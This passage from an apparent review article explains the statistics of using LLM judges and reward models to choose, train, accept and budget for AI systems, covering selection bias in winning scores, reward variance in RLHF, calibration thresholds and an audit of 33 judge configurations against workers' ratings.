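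Stronger judges did better, with recovery on a shared sample of 500 prompts ranging from 18.6% for Llama-3.3-70B to 69.4% for GPT-5.2. The reference scores probably came from a language model rather than people, since the data match Landesberg and Narayan's, whose reference labels came from GPT-5. If so, these figures measure agreement with GPT-5, and recovery against human judgements could be higher or lower.

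### The winner's score is too high

Picking the highest score favours answers that are good and also answers that got lucky. The winner's score therefore tends to overstate its quality, even when it was the right choice. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for systems that propose changes to themselves and keep whichever tests best. With $K$ candidates and a fresh test set, the expected overstatement is

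$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and $\kappa_K$ is the average of the largest of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten candidates, $\kappa_K$ is 1.54.

Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a system, the measured scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, and half of their variance is noise. On average, the version with the highest measured score will score 6.2 points above the mean of the ten, but its true score will be 3.1 points above the mean.

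The correction halves every lead and keeps the order the same if every candidate's score is equally noisy, but it can change the order if some scores are noisier. Suppose A leads the mean by 6 points and B by 4. The developer tested A on only a few tasks, so $h^2$ is 0.3 for A, compared with 0.8 for B. The expected leads are then 1.8 points for A and 3.2 for B, so B is the better choice.

Keeping only the changes that seem to help makes the overstatement worse. Suppose a change makes a system 2 points worse, and the test's error has a standard deviation of 2 points. The change will look like an improvement 16% of the time. When it does, the developer will record an average gain of about 1 point, even though the system got 2 points worse.

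*Valuing Winners* (2026) separates the quality of the choice from the accuracy of the estimate. Regret is the true value of the best option minus the true value of the chosen one, so it depends only on which option the developer picks. Suppose A is worth 10 and B is worth 9, and their test estimates are 13 and 11. The developer picks A and has no regret, but anyone who budgets for a value of 13 will be 3 short.

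In a long list, a single badly overrated answer can be chosen over better ones. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) proves a bound on regret that grows with the reward model's largest error. It also studies a rule that picks at random, with higher-scored answers more likely to win. In its experiments, this rule helped when the reward model was weak. But the rule's probabilities depend on how far apart the scores are, so a ranking alone isn't enough to apply it.

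### Training uses the size of the reward

Developers can also use a reward model to train a language model through reinforcement learning from human feedback. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Each adjustment to the language model depends on how far apart the scores are.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow when the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers the language model is likely to write. Its lower bound on training time scales as the variance of those scores to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the bound. The paper also points out that a reward model that orders every pair correctly is always optimal for picking the best of several samples, so a model that is ideal for that task can still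 be poor for training if its scores are too close together.

To test this, they used ArmoRM's scores as the true reward and trained a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, with several reward models on a common scale. Five were ordinary reward models, which correctly ordered 58.7% to 66.0% of pairs of Pythia's own answers. Another squeezed ArmoRM's scores together but kept their order, so it ordered every pair correctly. Training with it still raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), even ArmoRM's own scores did worse than one of the ordinary reward models.

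After one epoch, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with the variance of the scores, −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's answers, and 0.94 with a simple average of variance and accuracy. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models. Accuracy matters more as training continues, because a language model trained for long enough on an inaccurate reward can start to get worse.

The sizes of the reward differences affect the final model as well as the speed of training. The usual training objective subtracts a penalty, with weight $\lambda$, for moving away from the original language model. The optimal model multiplies the original odds of one answer over another by $e^{\Delta/\lambda}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between their rewards. With $\lambda=0.5$, a difference of 1 multiplies the odds by 7.4 and a difference of 2 multiplies them by 55. Doubling every reward therefore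 keeps the order but produces a different model, however long training lasts.

Training also has to trade off performance on some prompts against performance on others. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples through a DPO run, the loss rose on 27% of them, although the average loss fell. They also ran a simulation in which preferences came from a reward model, so they knew the exact size of every difference in reward. Training Mistral-7B on these sizes raised the average reward by 50% more than training on the winners alone. This is close to a best case, because the sizes contained no error.

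### When a calibrated win probability is too little

Suppose a new system has a calibrated 0.6 chance of giving a better answer than the current one. A better answer gains the user 1 unit of value, and a worse one costs 3. The average result of switching is

$$0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$$

The new system has a 0.6 probability of winning a comparison, which would put it 70 Elo points ahead on a leaderboard, but switching to it still loses 0.6 per answer. Better calibration wouldn't reveal this loss, because the win probability is already correct.

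In general, if a win improves results by $G$ on average and a loss worsens them by $L$, switching is worthwhile only when the win probability is above $L/(G+L)$, which is 0.75 in the example. The judge's win rate doesn't measure $G$ or $L$. A developer can ignore them only when they are about equal, as the rule of adopting whichever system wins more often assumes.

The decision to involve a person is similar. Suppose a wrong answer costs a company $20, and a reviewer who catches every error costs $3 per answer. Review saves money on average when the chance of an error is above 0.15. If the judge estimates that chance at 0.10 and the true figure is 0.30, the company skips a $3 review and loses $6 on average. Calibration matters most near the cutoff, since an estimate of 0.50 leads to the same decision as a true figure of 0.70.

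If the reviewer has time for exactly 50 answers a day, though, an order is enough. The company can send the 50 riskiest answers without knowing how risky they are, as long as all errors are equally serious.

Calibration also depends on where the probability comes from. In Landesberg's pairwise test, probabilities that GPT-5 stated in words had an average calibration error of 0.12, compared with 0.27 for its token probabilities. A small margin between scores was a poor signal for when to ask for a reference label. The uncertainty in the scores, or disagreement between repeated scores, worked better but captured only 26% of the benefit of asking in exactly the right cases. Margins might fail partly because two equally good answers can have close scores, and a reviewer gains nothing by choosing between them. The best cases to check are those where the judge may be wrong and the mistake would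 be serious.

### Accepting everything above a standard

A developer who wants to publish every acceptable answer needs to know whether each one meets the standard. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested this kind of decision with 210 short science answers written for the study. Each answer had a checklist of ten points, and Zhu knew which ones it contained. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the points one by one and gave usable verdicts on 180 answers.

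Haiku accepted 10.4% of the missing points and rejected only 0.1% of the points that were present. It misjudged 4.7% of individual points overall, but when the pass mark was between four and seven points, it gave 4% to 10% of answers the wrong result, mostly by passing answers that should have failed. For a developer who cares more about blocking bad answers than about losing good ones, separate rates for wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are more useful than a single accuracy figure.

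Measuring those rates requires labels. Two reliability statistics that don't need labels can't show whether the judge's passes are deserved, because both depend heavily on the answers in the test. KR-20, which measures how consistently the points on a checklist rank the answers, was 0.52 for both Haiku's verdicts and the correct ones. The other statistic, designed for tests with a pass mark, was only 0.54 to 0.68 out of 1 for a scorer that never makes mistakes.

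### An audit against workers' ratings

Lyu and Thompson ran a much larger test of whether AI judges get the order and the level of ratings right. They compared 4,501 ratings from a survey of US workers with the scores of 33 judge configurations, which combined models from six families with different prompts and training. The workers rated AI answers to tasks from occupations in which they said they had experience. They used a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 meant that the answer was just good enough to use without edits.

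All 33 configurations ordered answers better than chance. When workers rated two answers to the same task differently, the median configuration agreed with their order 63.1% of the time, counting its ties as half. The best configuration with nearly complete data reached 65.8%, only slightly above the 64.3% reached by a simple model trained on word frequencies in 36,649 other rated answers.

The judges agreed much less about how many answers were acceptable:

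| Judge | Agreement with workers' order | Average rating compared with workers | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.5% | −3.23 | 3.0% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen, scoring a task's answers together | 65.8% | −0.65 | 51.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 54.5% | +0.12 | 78.4% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen, scoring answers one at a time | 59.6% | +1.21 | about 90% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.7% | +0.91 | 97.9% |
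| Workers | | 0 | 61.1% |

Opus and the second Qwen configuration were equally good at ordering answers, but one accepted almost nothing and the other almost everything. Llama gave nearly every answer an 8. GPT-OSS's average score was almost right, but its acceptance rate was 17.3 percentage points too high because many of its scores were close to the cutoff.

Lyu and Thompson then tested different ways of choosing a judge. For each method, they picked a judge using half of the tasks, measured its error in the acceptance share on the other half, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits. Choosing the judge whose order best matched the workers' gave an average error of 10.5 percentage points. Choosing the one with the most accurate acceptance share gave 5.8 points and reduced agreement with the workers' order by only 1.8 points. Choosing by average rating was worst, at 17.3 points, because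 it picked GPT-OSS every time.

The two Qwen configurations show that improving the order of a task's answers can make the overall level of their scores less accurate. Both used the same fine-tuned model, and scoring a task's answers together improved their order. But the correlation between Qwen's average score for a task and the workers' average fell from 0.215 to 0.096. The same pattern appeared with new tasks and workers. A likely reason is that Qwen partly converted its scores into ranks, which would give five good answers much the same scores as five bad ones. The cause isn't certain, because the prompt for joint scoring also included rated examples and asked fewer questions. The other models showed no clear drop of this kind.

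### Calibrating the rating or the acceptance

A developer with worker ratings can correct the level, but the correction has to target the quantity the developer wants to estimate. Lyu and Thompson first used isotonic regression to predict the average worker rating for each judge score, which removed almost all the average bias. But when they accepted every answer with a predicted rating of 7 or more, the acceptance share was still off by 10.7 percentage points for the median configuration. When they instead fitted the probability of acceptance directly and averaged it, the error was at most 0.1 percentage points.

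The first method fails because an average doesn't show how many ratings are above the cutoff. Suppose workers rate four answers 3, 8, 8 and 8, and the judge gives all four the same score. The predicted rating is 6.75, so the developer rejects all of them, although workers would accept three. In the extreme case, the prediction is the same for every answer. The average worker rating in the training data was 6.92, and always predicting that number is almost unbiased but accepts no answers.

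A constant fitted to the labelled data without any judge also gets the overall share of acceptable answers right, so an accurate share doesn't show that the judge can tell which answers are acceptable. The best configuration explained only 8.5% of the variance in individual ratings. At that level, calibrated predictions have a standard deviation of about 0.57 points, compared with 1.94 for the ratings. A developer could use such a judge to report what share of a batch is acceptable, although the constant would do as well if the batch resembled the labelled data. Using the judge to accept individual answers without review would be much riskier.

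The audit has only one worker's rating per answer, so it can't separate a judge's mistakes from a worker's. A second worker might have disagreed with the first, and such disagreement would lower both the agreement on order and the explained variance. But random disagreement shouldn't move the average rating, so it can't explain why Opus was more than 3 points harsher than the workers. Opus might have noticed faults that the workers missed. The ratings measure what workers would accept, which may differ from what is correct.

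Many of the 33 configurations also use the same Qwen model, so they are less varied than a reader might expect. Lyu and Thompson had examined the test data repeatedly before running the selection experiment, so its results describe these judges and may not predict how well the same selection rule would work on other judges.

### When a score difference can enter a cost-benefit calculation

Dividing a budget requires knowing how much each option is worth, even when the order is certain. Suppose a foundation has $90,000 and a reliable ranking of three proposals. A, the best, costs $90,000, and B and C cost $45,000 each. If A is worth 100 and B and C are worth 70 each, the foundation should fund B and C. If B and C are worth 40 each, the ranking is the same but the foundation should fund A.

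A difference between two judge scores can supply the missing size if these conditions hold:

1. Someone has measured the benefit on a sample of cases without using the judge, and the score difference predicts how large the benefit is as well as which option is better.
2. A point of difference is worth the same for every kind of case, or the developer has fitted a separate conversion for each kind.
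3. The new cases resemble the measured ones.
4. The score difference comes from fresh data, or the developer has shrunk it to allow for having picked the winner.
5. Benefits and costs add up in a single unit.

The second condition is that the unit of value must be the same for all prompts. Whitfill and Slocum prove that adding a different constant to the values for each prompt never changes which model is best. A judge may therefore be harsher on legal questions than on recipes, as long as one point is worth the same on both.

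The last condition can fail when an outcome is rare and severe. A thousand answers that each save a minute don't make up for one that gives dangerous medical advice, unless someone has specified how to weigh the danger against the time saved. Sood also warns that absolute safety thresholds may need more than a win rate. In such cases, a separate limit on dangerous answers is better than an average that includes them.

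Suppose a company that handles 10,000 answers a month is considering a new model that costs $4,000 a month more than its current one. On a sample with measured editing times, each additional point on the judge's scale saved three minutes of editing per answer, and a minute of editing costs $0.50. The new model scores 0.4 points higher than the current one, so the apparent benefit is 0.4 × 3 × $0.50 × 10,000, or $6,000 a month.

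But the company had tested ten models and picked the one with the largest lead. If the ten leads average zero and half their variance is noise, the expected true lead is 0.2 points. The benefit is then $3,000 a month, and the company should keep its current model.

If the sample includes editing times for both models, the company can also compare those times without the judge. Adding the judge's scores through prediction-powered inference would make the estimate more precise only to the extent that the scores predict editing time.
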